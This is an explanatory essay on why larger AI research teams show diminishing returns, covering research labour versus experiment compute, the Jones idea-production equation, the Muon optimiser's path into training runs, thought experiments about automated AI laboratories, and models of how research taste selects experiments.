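# Diminishing returns to larger AI research teams and how laboratories choose experiments

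## What limits research at an AI laboratory

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek are companies or institutes that develop large AI models. Their researchers look for ways to build better or cheaper models. Like other research organisations, a laboratory can run into diminishing returns, where past some point each added researcher brings less progress than the one before. AI research is also unusual in that most ideas need a test on expensive chips before anyone knows whether they work. A laboratory can therefore easily have more ideas than it can test, and more test results than its senior staff can evaluate.

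*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities, which are generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. Research labour is the thinking, coding and analysis in these activities, whether done by people or AI systems. Ten people plus AI systems that do the work of five more provide the labour of fifteen researchers. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, rather than to train or serve a released model. If a laboratory keeps 10,000 chips for experiments and a typical test occupies 1,000 of them for a week, it can run ten such tests a week, however many people it employs. The final training run, which produces the model a laboratory releases, often costs less than the experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute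 spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that such runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

### One idea's path into a final training run

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch of training data. AdamW, the long-time standard, scales the adjustment of each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's parameters as one matrix and evens out the adjustment across the matrix's directions, so that a few dominant directions do not take up most of the step. Muon is a convenient example because its history is unusually public, though it passed through several organisations rather than one.

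Proposals are easy to produce, but judgement about which ones deserve a week of somebody's time is scarce at this stage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) cites several recent optimisers whose inventors claimed to speed up training by 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, and notes that they had seen little use in real training runs. These are claims about algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so an optimiser that halves the compute needed doubles the efficiency. AI agents now add to the number of proposals. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes a group of agents that invents and screens optimisers.

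Then someone has to write the code. A large cluster splits each matrix across many chips, but Muon needs the whole matrix, so engineers have to gather the pieces without leaving the chips idle. NVIDIA, the chip maker, now supplies software for this. Coding time has traditionally been the scarce input at this stage, and AI has eased that shortage more visibly than any other. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. Research has not sped up in proportion. Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, points out that research output has not necessarily grown as much, because coding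 is only part of the job. He estimates that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output, but notes that colleagues disagree.

The first trial is a proxy experiment, a small, cheap test meant to predict how a change will behave in a much larger run. The blogger varunneal recounts that the optimiser Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The record fell from 45 minutes to roughly 2.2 within about a year. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, distrusts papers with good-looking results about optimisers and says, "I only trust speedruns." At this size (124 million parameters) a single run costs little, and the limit is good judgement about what to try next. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set coding agents to work on a version of the contest. Anthropic's Opus kept stopping, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours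 on small variations of the same settings.

A fair comparison also requires tuning, since a new optimiser needs its own learning rate and other settings, and the best values can shift as the model grows. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) proposes saving compute by searching widely on a narrow model, then shrinking the search each time the width doubles. Even then, the search can use almost four times as much compute as the full-size run, which receives only somewhat more than 20% of the total budget.

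Small tests can also mislead. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares the optimisers Muon and AdamW by how much a trained model learns, and how much it forgets, when researchers later train it on a new task. In models of 60 million parameters, Muon did better when the original training data was limited, but AdamW overtook it as the data increased. In bigger models, this reversal happened with substantially less data. A laboratory that looked only at short runs of small models would have picked the wrong optimiser for models that will be fine-tuned.

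So the idea needs a larger test, and experiment compute becomes the scarce input. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports trials on a model of 30 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens (word fragments), and on another of 72 billion, trained on 1 trillion. The benchmark run in *OPTScientist* used about 3 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth as many as the 30-billion-parameter model. Muon matched or beat AdamW in both models, but in the 30-billion-parameter design it did better when the researchers kept AdamW for one kind of layer, which a plain small model does not contain. The largest trials used about 5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. At the chip prices and utilisation rates that Denain and Wu assume for ordinary pretraining, one run of that size costs between $60,000 and $280,000, and a comparison needs several. A near-frontier experiment, whose size is a substantial fraction of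 the largest current training run, costs far more. If that training run costs $100 million, a test at a tenth of its size costs $10 million.

Nobody can give every promising idea a test like that, so senior researchers have to choose. They rely on research taste, the ability to pick the ideas and experiments that will prove most useful before testing them. If two of ten candidates work, finding both takes a little over seven tests on average in random order, but at most three for a researcher whose hunches place both in the top three. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites two DeepSeek inventions, a memory-saving form of attention and a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute, as signs of great taste. However, examples picked after the fact give little indication of how often the same people guessed wrong.

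Senior reviewers also have to decide whether a change that passed its tests is safe to include. A change that would save 10% of a $100 million run, but waste the whole run if it failed, is worth including only if its chance of failure is below about 9%. Failure loses more on a larger run, and Epoch AI suggests that the richest laboratories may stick to proven recipes for this reason.

The last limit is how many changes a laboratory can try in its frontier training runs. These runs can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note, so there are few each year. Each run has room for only a few changes because their risks add up. If ten changes each have a 2% chance of causing trouble, there is an 18% chance that at least one will, and engineers must then work out which. Careful preparation does not remove the risk. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) team, which built a family of open models,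 based its training recipe on small-scale experiments, but its 375-billion-parameter run still had sudden jumps in error, and the team had to return to earlier saved states. The optimizer Muon is one change that did make it into large runs. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant of it, and Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.

### Three ways for a doubled team to disappoint

Economists express the return to an input as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more researchers produce 0.4% more progress, the elasticity is 0.4. If it stays constant, doubling the team makes progress about a third faster, rather than twice as fast. The elasticity measures this shortfall but not its cause. People offer at least three explanations, often together: researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, ideas get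 harder to find as a field advances, and researchers lack the compute to test their ideas.

A team of ten working on optimisers might produce twenty ideas a month. If one in ten ideas works, the laboratory gains two improvements a month, and it might hire ten more people in the hope of gaining four.

Crowding would undermine the hiring plan if the newcomers read the same papers as the old team and half of their ideas duplicated the team's. The twenty people would then have thirty distinct ideas and three improvements between them. The laboratory can respond by assigning researchers to different areas, or by moving the new staff to another problem, such as training data. It can also aim for faster work instead of more staff, because a researcher who works twice as fast does not duplicate her own work.

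Good ideas become harder to find over time. Suppose the new researchers duplicate no one's work, but a year of successes has used up the easy gains and only one idea in twenty now works. Forty ideas then yield two improvements, the same as last year. The hiring still helped, because the original ten researchers would now find only one improvement. Better coordination does not solve this problem. The laboratory has to keep expanding its effort, find abler researchers, or open a line of work where easy gains remain. Chan, Winter and colleagues write that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all show this pattern, with a steady rate of progress requiring substantially more research labour over time.

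Scarce compute can also leave the team with only two improvements. In this case, the forty ideas are distinct and one in ten would work, but the cluster can run only twenty tests a month, so the other twenty ideas wait. More chips would help, as would a proxy experiment that uses less compute and still predicts well. Better research taste would also help, because a team that could identify the better half of its list would lose less by testing only that half.

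*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that an easy way to learn how labour and compute combine is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the imaginary laboratory picked tests at random from the list, truthful answers would look like this.

| Improvements per month | Original ten researchers | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Both |
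|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding, with compute to spare | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Harder ideas, with compute to spare | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Scarce compute | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The survey would distinguish crowding from scarce compute, because doubling both researchers and compute restores the full gain only where compute was the limit. It would not detect that new ideas were getting harder to find. A manager at a laboratory with that problem would correctly answer that twice the people would bring twice the improvements, even though the laboratory was progressing no faster than the year before.

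Formal models use separate symbols for the three limits: λ for the parallelisation penalty from crowding, φ for the effect of past progress on the difficulty of further progress, and σ for the elasticity of substitution, or how readily research labour can replace experiment compute. Of these, σ may be the least settled. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data from four laboratories. Labour and compute came out as substitutes in one model and as complements in the other, where more of one is of little use without more of the other.

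### Why AI agents raise the stakes

A laboratory has to recruit and train human researchers, but it can start AI agents as soon as it has chips to run them on. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing capacity to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty in either direction, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. They divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens a day that OpenAI could generate by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI models produce on a task that would take a person a working day. The estimate assumes agents of expert standard at today's running costs, and it includes capacity that now serves customers. Agents do not yet meet that standard on every task. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can complete.

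A laboratory's supply of chips grows more slowly than its research labour can grow when AI agents do the work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projects compute growth if each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds a year to the wait for the next. Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Research labour could therefore grow by a factor of a thousand while compute for experiments grows by a factor of a few, and past data offer little guidance on that combination.

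How much a laboratory would gain from adding AI researchers depends on which explanation for diminishing returns is right. If the problem is crowding, a million copies of one model may mostly repeat one another's work, though their speed would still help somewhat. If ideas are getting harder to find, a workforce that grows quickly enough could more than offset the difficulty. If compute is the limit, researchers would wait longer to run their experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading companies about a hypothetical 900-fold increase in research labour (thirty digital copies of each employee, each thinking thirty times faster). The interviewees mainly expected compute for experiments to hold progress back.

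Steps that AI does not speed up also limit research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that the Stanford economist Charles Jones has argued that research steps which are hard to improve become the bottleneck for the rest. If an idea takes ten weeks from proposal to decision and five of those are coding, agents that write code instantly can at most halve the time. Laboratories have nonetheless sped up somewhat. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

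### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory shows what follows from an assumption about crowding or compute, but not whether any laboratory fits it. Statistics on past research can put numbers on the assumptions, but staff and compute grew together in the years they cover, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Company records give spending and headcount, but not what one more researcher would have added. Technical reports show how a laboratory tests a change, though mostly for changes that were kept. Forecasting models use all these figures to estimate the pace of progress, so errors in the figures carry over into the estimates.

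Surveys can reveal what insiders have not published, but they are less reliable. When METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, it objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and recalled its own earlier difficulty in getting calibrated answers to such questions. Controlled tests are better at establishing cause and effect, but they are getting harder to run. In another METR study, on how much AI speeds up software developers, 30% to 50% of the participants said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so METR (2026) treats its estimate of the speedup as a likely lower bound. Direct observation of a laboratory captures the real work, but many things change there at once, and outsiders may not see the data. One of Anthropic's founders conceded in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development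 amid slowdown calls, research group says* that the company's redactions to METR's November assessment make the work harder to check.

An experiment inside a laboratory would come closest to showing what limits its research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes randomly assigning teams different amounts of research labour and experiment compute. The paper describes this as expensive and suggests a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour.

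## Theory: what an extra researcher adds

Most theoretical work on the returns to research staff starts from an equation that an economist wrote for whole countries. Growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a different rule for how researchers produce ideas. With labour as the only input, the rule is:

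rate of improvement = δ × A^φ × L^λ

Here A is the current level of technology, which for an AI laboratory could be its algorithmic efficiency. L is the current research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that covers everything else. The exponent φ (phi) represents ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed team, each doubling of efficiency takes the same time if φ is 1, and longer than the last if φ is below 1. The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelisation penalty. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress, and at lower values crowding wastes more of the added effort.

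| Increase in staff | Rate of progress at λ = 0.4 | At λ = 0.6 | At λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 4 times | 5 times |
| 50 times | 4.8 times | 10.5 times | 15.5 times |

These are immediate effects, and they fade if φ is below 1. If φ = 0.5, a laboratory with a constant staff will see its percentage rate of improvement halve by the time it has quadrupled its algorithmic efficiency. With λ = 0.4, it would need 5.7 times the staff to get the old rate back. In the long run, growth in Jones's model depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, rather than on how many there are. At these values, staff growth of 10% a year would sustain progress of 8% a year.

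Nobody has established the value of λ for AI research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden use λ = 0.6 in the same kind of equation for AI software, and say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for the value. They then halve it to 0.3 because they attribute half of software progress to labour and half to compute, so ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* tries 0.1 in place of 0.7. At 0.1, ten times the staff would speed up progress by only about a quarter.

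### Where the extra effort goes

Unlike most goods, the same idea can be used by any number of people at once. Economists call this nonrivalry, and *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) explores what it implies for economic growth. One consequence is that repeated discoveries add very little. If a second team invents the same optimiser, it adds only some reassurance that the optimiser works.

The economist Gabrovski models firms that choose research projects without coordinating. The number of firms that choose any one idea then follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random choices produce. If a laboratory has 100 equally good ideas, 50 researchers who each pick one at random cover about 39 of them, 100 cover 63, 200 cover 86 and 400 cover 98. The first doubling raises output by about 60% and the last by about 14%. In the Jones equation, this means λ falls from roughly 0.7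 to 0.2. An estimate of λ is therefore reliable only near the team size it was measured at.

Researchers can avoid picking the same idea by talking to each other, but talking takes time. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the people already doing the work have to teach the newcomers. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among ten people to 780 among forty. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it with each colleague. Ten people then have 355 hours between them for research, forty have 820, and eighty have only 40. Real organisations avoid most of this by splitting into small groups with leaders. Still, the Jones equation can't represent a case like Brooks's, because with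 any positive λ more staff always means faster progress.

Some steps have to wait for others, however many people are free. In computing, this limit is described by Amdahl's law. According to Envisioning, a technology glossary, the share of a job that must run in sequence caps the speedup from running the rest in parallel. Suppose a project takes one researcher ten weeks. Two of those weeks are a training run that nobody can shorten, and the other eight are analysis that any number of people can share. Ten researchers finish in 2.8 weeks, which is 3.6 times as fast. A hundred finish in about 2.1 weeks, or 4.8 times as fast, and no team, however large, can be more than five times as fast.

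The same arithmetic limits how much AI agents can add when they speed up only some tasks, such as coding. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on a field therefore depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies similar reasoning to AI research. Software that gets more research out of each chip acts like growth in the number of automated researchers, but these gains alone eventually stall because there are tasks AI cannot do.

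Finally, later hires tend to be weaker if a laboratory takes the best applicants first. If the second ten researchers are 60% as productive as the first ten, doubling the team adds only 60% to its useful labour, even without crowding. An economist who measured labour by headcount would infer a λ of about 0.7. That estimate reflects the error of counting unequal researchers as equal, rather than crowding. The distinction matters a good deal when applying a λ from human research to AI agents.

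### A thousand copies of the same researcher

Researcher quality does not decline when a lab adds copies of one strong AI researcher, because the thousandth copy is as able as the first. A λ estimated from human headcounts would be too pessimistic in this respect.

Coordination should also get easier. Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies of a model can start with identical knowledge of a project, without years of education or onboarding, and can share code and experiment logs. That removes much of the teaching that slowed Brooks's projects. Someone still has to divide the work and combine the results, which in human teams falls partly to senior researchers with limited attention.

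Duplication, on the other hand, could get much worse. The example with 100 ideas assumed that researchers choose independently. If identical copies all chose from the same 20 ideas, a hundred of them would cover only those 20, compared with 63 for a hundred independent researchers, and adding another thousand copies would not help. Trammell regards the lack of diversity among today's models as a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

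In a discussion under *Rebooting the singularity*, a post introducing a paper that Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote, a critic objected that running two AI systems is not like hiring two researchers, since each human brings new ideas, training and background. Davidson's co-author replied by imagining a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. He granted that the copies would bring nothing new at first, but argued that engineers can retrain and come up with fresh ideas. The alternative, he added, is to hire from a fixed pool of talent in which each further recruit is on average weaker than Ava. He concluded that total research effort would rise roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

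The critic accepted this for a couple of copies but not for a whole company of Avas, where everyone would share her blind spots and nobody would disagree with her. Ava's copies would supply more good working hours than weaker recruits, and those hours are most useful on problems that a manager can divide in advance, such as a thousand separate bugs. The critic has the better case on open-ended search, where the difficulty is thinking of something that nobody has tried.

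A laboratory could try to make the copies differ by giving them different instructions or training them on different material. Teams of current models lack diversity, but Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones, because a neural network is easier to change than a brain.

### Faster and better thinkers

The Jones equation measures labour as an amount, so one researcher working at twice the speed counts the same as two researchers. But the faster researcher avoids duplicated work, doesn't have to coordinate with a second person, and finishes a chain of dependent steps sooner. Speeding up all of a team's work fiftyfold makes its progress fifty times faster, while having fifty times as many people makes it only 4.8 times faster at λ = 0.4.

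The distinction matters a great deal for AI agents, which could be both numerous and fast. If a laboratory had fifty times the workers, each thinking fifty times as quickly, treating this as 2,500 times the labour would give a 23-fold acceleration at λ = 0.4. Applying the penalty only to the number of workers would give about 240-fold. Progress could therefore still be fast under a harsh penalty on the number of workers, if the laboratory can use its chips to run fewer, faster agents.

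The larger figure is based on the assumption that everything speeds up, but experiments take as long as before. Faster researchers could use the wait for results to plan better experiments, but how much this helps depends on how much planning can improve an experiment.

A better researcher is worth more when crowding is more severe. Suppose that replacing everyone in a team of 100 with excellent researchers would double its pace. To get the same result by adding average recruits, the laboratory would need about 170 more people at λ = 0.7 and about 470 more at λ = 0.4, where crowding is worse.

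Sometimes adding average researchers does not make a discovery more likely. If each of a hundred researchers has an independent 1% chance of finding a crucial idea this year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. But if the idea depends on a connection that none of them can see, adding more researchers like them leaves the chance at zero. An AI system that had absorbed the literature of several fields might see such connections, and headcounts from past research could not be used to predict how much it would add. Those headcounts are also no evidence that such connections exist, so this possibility is a reason for wider uncertainty more than for a higher forecast.

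### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

The 2025 blog post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to gauge these quantities without an equation. It asks readers to compare three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing on NVIDIA H100 chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
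| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier AI company | Typical of a frontier company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier laboratory of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same laboratory with 200,000 AI researchers who each think fifty times faster than a person. Readers are supposed to ignore practical questions, such as whether SlowCorp could spread a training run over half a billion chips.

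The post's author expects NormalCorp to match SlowCorp's total progress in at most about a tenth of its year. NormalCorp has 50 times SlowCorp's thinking time and 5 times its staff. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as much of both as NormalCorp, and its staff are also better. AutomatedCorp should therefore also progress at least roughly ten times faster than NormalCorp, and the author's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would be only a little faster, has to explain the difference.

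The guess that AutomatedCorp would be 20 times as fast as NormalCorp already allows for a lot of friction. The author tried to compensate for crowding with the different staff ratios, which amount to an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Each step then multiplies useful labour by a little over three. If labour were all that mattered, fifty times the speed and three times the useful labour would make AutomatedCorp about 160 times as fast as NormalCorp. The guess is presumably lower because compute does not grow. In the comments, one reader thought 10 more likely than 20, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights fifty times over. The author replied that even at an exponent of 0.4, about the harshest penalty they had heard of, the extra workers would still make research five times as fast, on top of the fiftyfold gain from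 thinking faster.

The usual objection is that scaling up may not mirror scaling down. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the usual amount would hardly help. A company like NormalCorp has presumably balanced its spending on salaries and chips, so removing labour could hurt more than adding it helps. The author doubts that the effect is large. Research compute grew more than ten-million-fold in the roughly twelve years after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, so research has evidently worked across a huge range of conditions. Companies also cannot hire researchers who think fifty times faster, so their current balance of spending is little evidence of what such researchers would be worth.

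In a more general reply, the author imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than humans and whose researchers are only as good as our median ones. If they ran the same thought experiment, their NormalCorp would look like our SlowCorp. They too might suspect that more labour would hardly help, and they would be wrong if our own intuition about SlowCorp is right. The author argues that we should expect the two jumps to be similar unless we have a specific reason to think that returns run out at just our level.

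There may be such a reason. Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every researcher, and that today's methods would be hopeless for using them. A company that had developed under those conditions would have automated its tuning and learned to finish large training runs in a day. Some of SlowCorp's slowness therefore comes from the sudden change rather than the shortage of labour, and AutomatedCorp would get no matching speedup from that part. This weakens the case for a factor of ten, but the argument still supports some speedup for AutomatedCorp, since even a well-adapted SlowCorp would probably be slower than NormalCorp.

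The author and a critic also disagree about what the growth in compute since AlexNet shows. The critic argued that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier, and that their number did not grow, because the largest training runs grew along with the supply of chips. The author answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many tests close to that size. It would then use about a thousand times less training compute, a loss the author equates with a little over four years of algorithmic progress. This approach works only if discoveries on smaller models still help. The critic doubted that anyone could have developed today's reasoning models through experiments on a system as weak as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019.

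### Is there a limit to how many researchers can help?

With a fixed λ, the Jones equation sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. At λ = 0.4, it implies that a laboratory with about 600 billion times the staff could make a year's progress in ten minutes. Trammell thinks this is plainly wrong. He imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers joined the team, they could not double it in ten minutes, because people have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

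So he adds another input, which he calls parallelisation technology. It covers whatever lets people or agents divide research, carry out the parts at the same time and recombine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the labour available and the labour that current tools can absorb. Extra researchers help in the ordinary way until the tools can absorb no more labour. After that, they add nothing until the tools improve, and improving the tools is itself research.

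Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, because tools for working together kept up. That could change if AI agents multiplied very quickly. Copies are easier to coordinate, which might raise the ceiling a long way at first, but this would happen only once, and a workforce that kept growing could reach the new ceiling too. Whether progress keeps accelerating therefore depends partly on how fast the ceiling rises. In AI research, faster chips would help raise it, because each step of a training run has to wait for the one before, and more chips mainly allow more runs in parallel. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a related limit, the time each cycle takes from better AI to better AI research and back.

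One weakness of the argument is that it includes no estimate of where the ceiling is. If a billion agents can work usefully with current tools, a laboratory with a million can ignore the ceiling and use the ordinary equation. Agents may also be able to raise the ceiling in ways that people cannot. Davidson and Houlden suggest that copies could share their internal states directly instead of using words, and guess that better coordination might be worth a factor of three to ten. This would help agents divide their work but would not shorten a training run.

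A ceiling on researcher numbers also matters less if most of the gain comes from something other than numbers. Trammell says that AI researchers could become more capable over time, and that unlike human staff they will presumably not leave to found competitors. He claims only that forecasters have left out a quantity that could delay rapid progress.

He proposes measuring it by setting larger and larger groups of agents to work on a well-defined problem for a fixed period and seeing when additional agents stop helping. His example is speeding up the training of a small language model, as in the public contest that produced Muon. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far the ceiling moves. However, training runs in that contest last only minutes, so agents spend little time waiting for results. A laboratory that tests ideas in runs lasting weeks would probably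 reach its ceiling with fewer agents.

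## Theory: what better selection of experiments adds

Extra researchers, human or AI, give a laboratory more ideas to choose from. How much it gains from them depends on how well it can tell good ideas from bad ones before testing. For a simple model of research taste, suppose a laboratory has n ideas but enough compute to test only one. The values of the ideas follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the laboratory tests the one with the highest forecast. The correlation between forecast and true value, ρ (rho), measures taste. A researcher with ρ = 0 is guessing. One with ρ = 0.3 picks the better of two random ideas 60% of the time, and one with ρ = 0.6 does so 70% of the time. The laboratory can then expect to beat an average idea by:

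expected gain = ρ × M(n)

Here M(n) is the average value, in standard deviations, of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) as a simple upper bound, so M(n) rises very slowly once n is large. The formula multiplies M(n) by ρ because a high forecast reflects partly real merit and partly luck.

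| Ideas to choose from | Gain at ρ = 0.3 | At ρ = 0.6 | At ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |

A laboratory that judges ten ideas at ρ = 0.6 gains about as much (0.92 standard deviations) as one that judges a thousand at ρ = 0.3 (0.97). If one standard deviation is worth a 2% saving in training compute, both save a little under 2%, but the laboratory with poorer judgement needs a hundred times as many ideas. With 100 ideas, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.4 helps about as much as having fourteen times as many ideas. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 helps only about as much as having three and a half times as many.

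Drug research may illustrate the value of better selection. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) notes that the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s, yet the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. In the paper's model, a company screens many candidates and passes on those that score above a threshold. Over much of the range studied, raising the correlation between the screen and the clinical outcome by 0.1 improved the share of good candidates more than screening ten times as many. When the screen predicted clinical outcomes poorly, screening more candidates hardly helped.

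They suspect that the industry has used up its best screens. Once a laboratory test or animal model has led to good treatments for a disease, researchers move on to diseases that lack such a test. This remains a hypothesis because companies rarely measure how well their screens predict which drugs will work in patients. Something similar could happen in AI research if small-scale tests have already found most of the improvements they can detect. Good ideas would then become harder to find because only large runs could show that they work.

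### When more proposals pay

Most laboratories can test more than one idea. Suppose a laboratory with 100 ideas can test ten and learns the exact value of each one it tests. The best idea it finds will be about 2.0 standard deviations above average at ρ = 0.3, and about 2.3 at ρ = 0.6. Better taste doubled the gain with one test but adds only about a sixth with ten, because the tests correct many bad forecasts.

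Taste matters even more if the laboratory can keep every improvement it finds. If the average idea does nothing and the gains are additive, the same ten tests yield a total gain of about 7 standard deviations at ρ = 0.3 and 11 at ρ = 0.6. AI laboratories are between the two cases, since a large training run can include several changes but not dozens.

Extra ideas also help more when more of them are tested. At ρ = 0.3, going from 100 ideas to 1,000 while still testing ten raises the best find from 2.0 to about 2.3. Testing 100 of the 1,000 raises it to about 2.9.

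The bell curve may understate the value of rare, very good ideas. Suppose instead that ideas become a quarter as common with each doubling in quality. Under this heavy-tailed distribution, the best of 1,000 ideas is about ten times as good as the best of ten, compared with about twice as good under the bell curve. A large pool of ideas is then much more valuable, provided the laboratory can recognise the exceptional ones.

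Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, analyzed the gains from about 1,500 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing. An A/B test shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Bing typically ran each test for a week on about 20 million users. The gains had such heavy tails that the fitted distribution has infinite variance, meaning that a few huge successes account for much of the total. In that case a company should test many ideas on fewer users each, because even a small test will detect a huge success. They estimate that doing so would raise Bing's gains almost in proportion to the number of ideas tested. Bing could run 20% more experiments just by no longer filtering out ideas beforehand.

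This challenges the case for taste. Where tests use few resources and a few big wins matter most, experts who filter ideas may do harm by rejecting an odd one that would have worked. The advice reverses when the tails are thinner. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), which builds on this work, restates the result that a company with few users to experiment on should then put them all into one test.

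It isn't clear which case describes an AI laboratory. Some inventions have been worth far more than the typical tweak, which suggests heavy tails. But Bing's small tests measure the same thing as its large ones, only less precisely, whereas a test on a small language model can be precise and still mispredict results at larger scale, as happened with the optimisers whose ranking reversed with more training data. Running many small tests works only for big improvements that are visible at small scale.

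The new ideas also have to differ from the old ones. If 1,000 ideas are variations on one theme and their values correlate at 0.75, the best is only 1.62 standard deviations above average, even with perfect judgement. The best of ten unrelated ideas is 1.54 above. A thousand copies of one AI model could easily produce ideas this similar.

### When senior researchers run out of time

So far the quality of judgement has not depended on the number of ideas, but in practice somebody has to read the proposals. Suppose senior researchers have 50 hours a week for reading, and each member of their team writes two proposals a week. An hour spent on a proposal gives ρ = 0.6, and doubling the reading time halves the variance of the error. The laboratory tests the proposal that the senior researchers rate highest.

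| Team size | Proposals a week | Reading time for each | ρ | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 hours | 0.86 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.5 hours | 0.76 | 1.43 |
| 25 | 50 | 1 hour | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 100 | 30 minutes | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 200 | 15 minutes | 0.35 | 0.96 |

Adding people stops improving the choice of experiments once the team reaches around ten. After that, each new member makes the choice slightly worse, because the seniors have less attention for each proposal. They could avoid this by reading 20 proposals carefully and ignoring the rest, but then the extra people add nothing. Results can also pile up. If the seniors can interpret 20 results a week and the team produces 40, then after ten weeks there are 200 unread results, and a new one has to wait ten weeks.

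Delegation can help a lot, even when the delegates are mediocre judges. Suppose junior staff with ρ = 0.3 cut the 200 proposals to 20, which the seniors then read for two and a half hours each. The expected gain rises to about 1.9, compared with 1.43 when the seniors read 20 at random. This makes the team of 100 useful again, although the juniors have to spend time reading proposals.

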